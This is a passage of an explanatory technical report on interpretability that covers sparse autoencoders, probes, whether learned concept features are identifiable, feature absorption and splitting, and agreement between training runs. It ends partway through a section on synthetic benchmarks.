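# Validating learned concept features without ground truth, and testing whether they help models

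## Concept features and the three questions asked about them

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. These vectors carry the information about the input that later layers use, but the numbers are unlabeled. Interpretability research looks for ways to express them in terms a person can understand, such as "this text is in French" or "this animal is striped."

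A *concept* is a property that a person can name and recognise in examples. A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally. A *latent* is one unit of a learned representation. It has a value for each input and serves as an estimate of a feature. A latent is *concept-aligned* when its value tracks one concept and little else. In the literature, "feature" often means what this report calls a latent. Estimates would ideally be checked against *ground truth*, an independent record of which features or concepts are present, but for most networks nobody has such a record.

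### Superposition

A neuron is a single entry in the activation vector. Some neurons stand for one concept, but others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions.

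The account assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's current value. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. Any further directions must overlap with others, so a readout of one feature picks up traces of the others, which researchers call interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature absent from four inputs in five), it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so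 they can share space with little interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two yes-or-no features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 means that only the second is, and 0 means that neither or both are. If each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

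A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. If two features lie on perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy-model results apply to real networks.

### Three routes to concept-aligned latents

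The oldest of the three main approaches learns *disentangled representations* using autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from an intermediate code. The method assumes that a few independent factors generate the data. In dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background, these factors include position, shape and size. The goal is a code in which each latent variable tracks one factor.

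A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) starts from the human vocabulary instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that first predicts the values of concepts from the input and then predicts the final label from those values. A user who spots a wrong concept value can replace it and see how the prediction changes. However, somebody has to choose the concepts in advance and, in the standard version, label them in the training data. The concept names can also mislead if the predicted values carry extra information about the final label, a problem known as *leakage*.

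*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are trained on the activations of an already trained network and need no labels. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the *dictionary*. In a CBM, people fix the concepts before training, whereas an SAE learns its latents during training. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this difference to explain why SAEs suit a researcher who does not know which concepts to look for. People name the latents after training, which can be a lot of work because there can be millions of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

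### One vector through a sparse autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E and applies ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder multiplies the resulting latent values z by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here b and c are learned offsets and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

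L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the sizes of the latent values, multiplied by a chosen weight λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input without having to separate anything. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the SAE has four latents: "written in French" with direction (1, 0), "computer code" with (−1, 0), "contains a date" with (0, 1) and "mentions a dog" with (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions, b is zero and every entry of c is −0.5. A French sentence about a dog has the activation x = (3, −1). Multiplying by E gives 3, −3, −1 and 1. Adding c gives 2.5, −3.5, −1.5 and 0.5, and ReLU then gives z = (2.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The decoder adds 2.5 times the French direction to 0.5 times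 the dog direction and returns x̂ = (2.5, −0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, so the loss is 3.5.

With no offset, the same SAE would have reconstructed x perfectly but had a penalty of 4. The less accurate solution therefore has the lower loss. This illustrates a bias that Gao and colleagues point out in the penalty, which shrinks every positive latent value towards zero. Their alternative, *TopK*, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the sparsity directly. In the example, k = 2 gives back (3, −1) exactly, while k = 1 gives (3, 0), which no longer represents the dog. The layout also has a weakness, because a French comment inside computer code would activate two opposite directions, which would cancel.

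Two numbers summarise an SAE's performance. *L0* is the average number of latents active on an input, which is 2 in the example. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) defines *explained variance* as the share of the variation in the original activations that the reconstruction preserves. If the average squared error were 0.5 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean were 10, explained variance would be 1 − 0.5/10, or 95 per cent.

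Good reconstruction and sparsity scores do not show that the latents mean anything. An SAE of unlimited width could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would only be a lookup table. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a suite of tests for SAEs, uses this case to argue that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy cannot determine whether a dictionary is interpretable.

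### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from a network's internal activity. Neuroscientists had already used linear decoders to study what biological neurons represent, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts. A probe that works shows that the information is somewhere in the activations. To find out how concentrated it is, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used *k-sparse probing*, which limits the classifier to at most k neurons.

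The same test can be applied to SAE latents. To probe for French, SAEBench compares each latent's average value on French and non-French texts, picks the k latents with the largest difference, and trains a linear classifier on only those latents. If k = 1 gives high accuracy, a single latent is enough to distinguish most French texts from the rest.

How much this shows about alignment depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for "is a politician". If the negative examples are names of people who are not politicians, a neuron that responds to all political content will pass. If they are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will pass too. The probe's errors also help show what a unit represents. If a probe for French text finds most of it but also fires on much else, this suggests the unit is polysemantic or broader than the concept. If the probe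 is nearly always right when it fires but misses many cases, the unit may represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

Probing also requires someone to have thought of the concept. Gao and colleagues, who checked their SAEs against 61 labelled tasks, call the method's strong assumptions about which features are natural a major limitation. A poor score from a linear probe is also weak evidence that a feature is absent, since in the case where one number encodes two features, a nonlinear decoder can read both.

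### What alignment means

A probe measures correlation, which can be misleading. If all the large shapes in a set of images happen to be on the left, a latent that tracks position will predict size quite well. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) therefore defines alignment by what happens under intervention. It describes a person with a knob for each concept and a display of the latents, who turns a knob and watches which latent changes. If the match is clear, the knob's name can be applied to the latent without changing its meaning.

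For this transfer of names to work, the definition requires each latent to depend on only one concept. If that concept stays fixed, forcing changes in all the others must not change the latent. The latent must also, on average, move steadily in one direction as its concept increases. Every concept needs at least one latent but may have several, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings both track temperature.

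The one-concept condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and Marconato and colleagues prove that it is not enough. For example, a latent could depend on size alone but take the values 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 as a shape grows through five sizes. It would be perfectly disentangled, but a person watching it could not tell whether a higher value means a larger shape. The steady-movement condition rules out such latents.

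A latent is aligned with a particular observer's concept, which need not be one of the factors that produced the data. For example, people judge an apple by its redness and know little about the biology that ripened it. Observers may also differ from each other, as when a doctor and a patient need different vocabularies for the same scan. Calling a latent "interpretable" is therefore incomplete without specifying for whom.

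### Three ways ground truth can be missing

The knob test assumes that somebody can set the concepts at will, or at least knows their values. Often only the labels are missing. For example, anyone can tell a striped animal from a plain one, but nobody has labeled the million photographs in the dataset. Annotators can supply those labels, given time and money.

However, labels on inputs do not show what the network represents. Even if we knew exactly which sentences were in French, we would not know whether the network has a feature for French, for Romance languages, or for accented letters. According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers train SAEs on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy because internal features have no labels. Some of these features may not have a human name either. Elhage and colleagues imagine the protein-folding system AlphaFold relying on a chemical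 structure that nobody at first understands. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) says that language models probably divide the world into different concepts than people do, which would bias human explanations of the models' units.

There may also be no single correct list of features. "Cat plus car" and "cat minus car" together carry exactly the same information as "cat" and "car". The first pair look like mixtures and the second like proper features, but preferring the second requires an extra assumption about what makes a feature natural. Mathematical impossibility results make this problem precise. No amount of labelling would remove it, because a fuller record of the inputs fits both descriptions equally well.

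### Real, correctly described, useful

People make three different claims about a latent: that it is a real feature of the model, that its description is correct, and that it is useful. They can easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

Shi and colleagues sort claims that a feature is "real" into six levels. The two weakest are that the activations contain some information about the feature and that a stated kind of decoder can read its value accurately. A probe supports only these two. The next two are that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction and that the network behaves as before when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The two strongest are that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway and that an account built on features correctly predicts what happens in situations it was not fitted to.

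A latent can fit its description well and still misrepresent the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that might fire on 95 per cent of such tokens and skip the rest for no apparent reason. The sparsity penalty can cause this, because if another latent already fires on a particular word, the SAE can save an activation by encoding the first letter in that latent too. The exceptions then come from the SAE's training and need not correspond to any boundary inside the network.

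A description is correct when it picks out the inputs on which the latent is active. This follows the formal definition of a concept in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), which pairs a description with exactly the set of objects that satisfy it. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because the set stays the same, whereas translating it into "unum" (one) changes the set. A genuine pattern of activity can easily have the wrong label. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high interpretability score because it covers every case in which the unit fires, even though it also covers a great many in which the unit does not.

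A latent's usefulness depends on the task and the alternative methods. A latent might help a person find a concept in text, help a model learn from fewer examples, or allow *steering*, which means changing a model's output by amplifying an internal direction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on a list of the words in the model's output vocabulary that the latent's direction favours. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear on the list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the listed words more likely.

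One latent, with variants of "primary" on its list, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It detects its concept well and its label is accurate, but it does not work for steering. Moderate amplification produced a sentence about a teacher, and strong amplification produced the word "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, with "hair" and its variants on its list, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent text about a girl with messy hair. Someone who chose latents for steering by the words that activate them, as was usual at the time, would have picked the first and rejected the second.

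## Whether the data determine one set of features

Choosing "cat" and "car" over their sum and difference requires an assumption from outside the data. Researchers call features *identifiable* when the data and a stated set of assumptions allow only one set of features. Sets that differ only in order, sign or scale usually count as the same, because each feature still tracks the same property. If features are not identifiable, two people can correctly train the same method on the same data and get different features, with no way to tell from the data which set is right.

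### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that data alone never single out one set of independent factors. In their setting, two or more independent factors z generate an observation x, such as an image, and the learner sees only x. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

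The simplest case has two factors with standard normal distributions. Let z₁ be the size of a shape and z₂ its horizontal position, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Both new variables have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the u's are distributed exactly like the z's. The z's can be recovered as z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2, so the same images can be described as generated from u₁ and u₂. Raising u₁ by one unit makes the shape 0.71 units larger and moves it 0.71 units to the left. More images would not help the learner choose between the two descriptions, because both yield the same images equally often. No code can separate both size from position and u₁ from u₂.

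A plain rotation works here because it leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged. For other distributions, the proof first replaces each factor by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed, and then converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. It multiplies the result by a rotation-like matrix with no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.84 and 0.5. The matching normal values are 1 and 0, a 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.71 and 0.71, and reversing the conversions gives 0.76 and 0.76. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

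The theorem covers arbitrary processes, and real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore leave open whether unsupervised disentanglement can work in practice, but conclude that it needs *inductive biases*, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A bias in the model makes the learner settle on one solution, but that solution is the true one only if the bias suits the data.

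Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that the leading methods of the time did not have the right biases. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with six settings and 50 random seeds each. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) Seeds and settings seemed to matter more for disentanglement than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

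### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One classical remedy assumes that the observation is a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes its coordinates dependent, because an extreme value of one then forces the other towards the middle, so the rotated description violates the assumption. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that such linear mixtures are identifiable. According to Locatello and colleagues, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the factors of nonlinear mixtures are in general not identifiable.

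SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Suppose some pictures show only a cat and others only a car. A dictionary with the directions "cat" and "car" needs one active latent for each picture. A dictionary with the directions "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" needs two, because a cat is half the sum plus half the difference. A limit of one active latent therefore rules out the second dictionary.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this argument. A dictionary satisfies the *spark condition* at k if two different sets of latent values, each with at most k active latents, never produce the same vector. The four-latent dictionary in the previous section's example fails at k = 2, because "written in French" and "computer code" cancel out at equal strength, giving the same vector as no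 active latents.

In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries of m directions that do satisfy the condition. For some finite set of sparse combinations, any two dictionaries that reproduce all the resulting vectors exactly, using k latents per vector, must be identical apart from order and scale. In the version that Song and colleagues use, this set has k × C(m, k)² members, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. That is 940,800 combinations for 16 latents with three active, and more than 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 latents with 32 active. Fewer examples might be enough, but nobody can check from a finite sample whether a language model's activations contain the combinations that the theorem needs. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and treat agreement between real SAEs as empirical evidence, without a formal guarantee.

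Extra datasets can also restore uniqueness. Much of the work in this area uses interventions, in which researchers change a factor and record the result, but Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need only filtered data. They treat a concept as a direction a in a space of underlying factors, and an observation's value for it is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩, where z is the vector of the observation's factors. The learner receives one unfiltered dataset and several others filtered, with some noise, for particular values of particular concepts.

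In the rotation example, the learner might compare all the images with a set filtered for large shapes. If it uses u₁ and u₂, it will find that the filter acts on their sum. This sum is size on a different scale, so the learner recovers the size of every shape whichever coordinates it started with.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n concepts are identifiable from n + 2 datasets, again ignoring order, scale and a constant shift. The main conditions are that the filtering noise is Gaussian and that the datasets vary enough. For any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered on the first and not on the second. Earlier results typically required about as many datasets as there are underlying factors. With 1,000 factors and only five concepts of interest, the number of datasets needed falls from about 1,000 to seven. The learner need not know which concepts each dataset was filtered on, but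 the datasets must already be filtered. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to essentially meet these conditions. The analogy is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it. An SAE usually trains on a single unsorted stream of activations, so uniqueness has to come from sparsity.

### Absorption, splitting and hedging

The uniqueness argument for "cat" and "car" relied on pictures that show one without the other. Many concepts never occur without a second, broader one. For example, every text about dogs is also about animals. Let a be the direction for "animal" and d the direction for whatever is specific to dogs, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A text about a dog has the activation a + d, which the correct dictionary represents with two latents. If the dog latent's direction changes to (a + d)/√2, that latent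 alone can produce the same vector with a value of √2. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the sparsity penalty on this text falls from 2 to 1.41 (before multiplication by its weight λ). If 10 texts in 100 are about animals and 4 of those are about dogs, the two latents are active 14 times in total under the correct dictionary and 10 times under the altered one.

This is *feature absorption*. The animal latent no longer fires on dogs, so it tracks "animals other than dogs", a category that the network may not use. The "starts with S" latent that skips certain words is another example. Absorption preserves reconstruction accuracy only if the strengths of the parent and child concepts rise and fall together. When a text can be strongly about animals and only slightly about dogs, a single fixed direction cannot reproduce every mixture of the two, so the SAE loses some accuracy by using fewer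 active latents.

*Feature splitting* appears when researchers widen the dictionary. A small SAE may have one latent for all animals, while a larger one has separate latents for dogs, cats and birds and none for animals in general. The concepts a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the chosen width. In *feature hedging*, an SAE with too few latents for the features in the data lowers its average error by putting parts of several correlated features into one latent.

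Too low an L0 has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. One feature, f₀, tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. When the researchers started another SAE from the correct solution but restricted its L0 to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of f₀'s direction during training. When f₀ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents picked up some of the opposite direction.

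A latent that mixes two features can reconstruct inputs better than one that correctly represents a single feature. Suppose f₀, at strength 1, is present in six out of ten inputs that contain f₁, and the SAE can use only the f₁ latent. If the latent's direction leaves out f₀, the average squared error is 0.6. Adding 0.6 of f₀ to the direction leaves an error of 0.4 when f₀ is present and 0.6 when it is absent, so the average squared error falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

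In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with a dictionary of the true features, both limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73 and the true features had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. They also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it whatever the starting point. Training with an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents but left many correct.

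For a language model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average overlap between dictionary directions, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In their artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, also roughly where sparse probes worked best. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 under 100. The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one, since some curves are flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

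### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed set of features can exist despite absorption and splitting. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M "atoms", and that the atoms' values can be recovered from the vector. They prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active latents. A smaller dictionary could describe every vector exactly only by using at least 2K latents on some inputs.

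Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M. Under a second theorem, the *recovery principle*, a dictionary of m latents with suitable sparsity still approximately recovers the most common atoms, and recovers more of them as m grows. The theorem guarantees recovery for any atom whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m, so a dictionary 16 times larger is guaranteed to recover only four times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

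The theory has a specific account of splitting. Consider atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE that spends one latent on this family will learn a direction close to "pet", which fires on all of it. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general pet latent disappears. With three, the SAE can represent all three atoms, and the pet latent returns. The directions are still not quite unique, because whenever the dog atom j brings the pet atom i with it,

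zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides use two latents, and each latent fires on the same inputs as before. So under the theory the data determine when "dog" is active, but they do not completely determine its direction.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn texts into single vectors. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The first prediction was that latents in small SAEs persist in larger ones. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent for one model and 69.4 per cent for the other had matches in all five larger SAEs. The second was that SAEs trained on different data share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent (and a median of 1 per cent) for principal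 components, the directions along which the data vary most. The third was that large SAEs recover both parent features and their children. On labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was highest in the two largest sizes. A latent for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then improved, as predicted. But the dip vanished when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones, so too low an L0 may have caused much of the splitting.

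These results count against the view that SAE latents are arbitrary, but they do not establish that atoms exist. Around 30 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist. The tests also used text embeddings, which summarise a whole input. Peng and colleagues say the natural next step is to test the internal layers of language models.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The most direct empirical test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice with different seeds and compare the results. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the comparison has to pair them up first. Song and colleagues define the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC) for two dictionaries A and A′ with m directions each as

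PW-MCC = (1/m) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|

The sum runs over the matched pairs, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing each direction in A with exactly one in A′. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. Suppose a₁ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two directions in A′, and a₂ has 0.8 and 0.1. Matching the most similar pair first gives 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The best pairing gives 0.8 and 0.8, so PW-MCC is 0.8. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are the same apart from order, sign and scale.

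Unrelated dictionaries do not score zero, because each direction has many candidates to match. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in n dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and is close to normal when n is large. The largest of m such values is around √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the nearest of m random directions has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

This is about 0.4 for m = 3,200 and n = 100, but about 0.1 for m = 73,728 and n = 2,304, even though there are far more candidates. A cosine of 0.4 can therefore be meaningless in one study and strong evidence of a relationship in another. The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the n dimensions. If activations mostly vary along fewer dimensions, two SAEs can easily exceed this level without sharing any individual feature.

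A cosine of 0.7 between two features in a large space rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out that one is an equal mixture of the other and a third feature, because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the rotation example, u₁ has a cosine of 0.71 with size, so it would count as a match for size even though it is half position. The absorbed dog latent would also count as a match for the pure dog direction.

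### What repeated training has found

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately and checked whether the two matchings agreed, which is stricter than comparing decoders alone. Song and colleagues cite overlaps as low as 30 per cent from this work.

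Song and colleagues got a more favourable result. They trained seven types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents and three seeds, on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, compared with about 0.16 expected by chance, given that the model's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. However, they chose each type's settings to maximise PW-MCC, so 0.80 is achievable but may not be typical. It is also compatible with the 30 per cent figure, because PW-MCC is an average similarity and the 30 per cent is the share of latents that pass a test.

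Similarity varied widely between latents. Those that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners in the other run, while the few that fired most often reached 0.96. Song and colleagues also had a language model describe the matched latents and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, the large majority, averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

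Similarity between runs also depends on the amount of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every similarity score with that of random dictionaries. When computing time was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement in when the latents fired and what effect they had lagged behind.

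Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same latent in the reference SAE, both with cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. For standard ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens.

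These figures may overstate how much two independent runs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same features as the data grow. But they assume that every best solution contains the same features, which is the point in dispute. More data can remove sampling noise, but it cannot determine one set of features if several would fit equally well however much data there was.

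Some of the disagreement between runs may be another case of the rotation problem. Ghosh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others, which found that the latents that change with the seed are clustered in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. Different runs would then find the same subspaces but different axes within them. The study also found that these unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, so their instability would matter less to someone interested in the model's main features.

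### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

A feature can be correct without appearing in every run. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The average similarity between the true features and their matches was 0.95, but the similarity between two runs (PW-MCC) was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs selected different ones. When a dictionary is too small, runs may recover different sets of real but rare features.

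Agreement between runs also doesn't make a feature correct, because runs with the same loss have the same biases. If L0 is too low, the loss pushes every run to mix the same correlated features. If a child concept always occurs with its parent, every run can activate one fewer latent through absorption. Principal components are an even clearer example because they are usually unique for a given dataset. Repeating the calculation therefore gives perfect agreement, but Peng and colleagues found that hardly any of the components carried over to different data.

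Song and colleagues want researchers to prioritise consistency, though they accept that it does not replace checking that a feature is faithful to the model. They argue that much SAE research already depends on consistency, because people publish SAEs for others to reuse, attach descriptions to individual latents, and remove or amplify those latents in experiments. If a latent appears with only one seed, conclusions about it may also hold only for that seed. Reconstruction error does not reveal this problem, because SAEs with similar errors can have very different PW-MCC scores. Two or three training runs are enough for a stable estimate of PW-MCC. In their artificial data, PW-MCC also tracked recovery of the true features when the dictionary was the right size, so they regard a low score as a warning that the SAE has not found a well-defined set of features.

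This is a good reason to report agreement, preferably for each latent separately, since readers can infer little from an average of 0.80 about a latent that fires twice in a million tokens. The case for discarding features that don't recur is weaker. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages and infrequent behaviours may be less consistent because they are rare, and that researchers who rely on consistency scores could overlook them.

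## Testing methods where the true features are known

Agreement between training runs does not show that features are correct, so researchers also test their methods on problems where the true features are known. They have used artificial activations, models of board games, one well-studied language task, and photographs that people have labelled. If a method finds the known features in these tests, researchers have a reason to trust it where the true features are unknown.

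This reasoning assumes that the substitute resembles the real network in every respect that affects whether the method works. A method that fails on the substitute will also fail on the real network if the real network is at least as hard a case. Successes depend more heavily on the assumption, because they carry over only if the substitute includes every difficulty that the real network presents, and nobody knows what all of those are.

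### Synthetic activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They generated each artificial activation vector as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, which varies moderately around 1. In one version of the data, each feature was present in one vector in 160, so an average vector contained 20 features. In the other, feature frequencies ranged from about three in a million to about six in a hundred, again with an average of 20 features per vector. This range imitates the long tail of rarely active latents in SAEs trained on language models.

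The researchers then trained TopK and three other types of SAE, each with the correct values for these data: 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.

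When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types explained around 70 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. When the frequencies were long-tailed, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

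A wrong dictionary can reconstruct this well because 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. For any given vector, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.4, so subtracting the vector's component along it removes 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the squared length. If 20 such steps all removed the same share, only 0.84²⁰, or 3 per cent, would remain. An SAE's encoder does not search this thoroughly, but it can fall well short of 97 per cent and still explain 70 per cent of the variance without the true features.

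TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, although the other three types failed to do so. Korznikov and colleagues conjecture that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The result is a little surprising because the true number of features typically varied between about 15 and 25 per vector, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to such variation. In the long-tailed version, no method recovered half of the features, so it is unclear how many of the rare ones any method could have found.

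The experiment shows that good reconstruction under a tight sparsity limit doesn't guarantee the right features. It is much weaker evidence that TopK finds a language model's features, because TopK itself missed most of the true features once their frequencies became more realistic.

In these data, features occur independently of each other. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added the correlations and hierarchies that cause hedging and absorption. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

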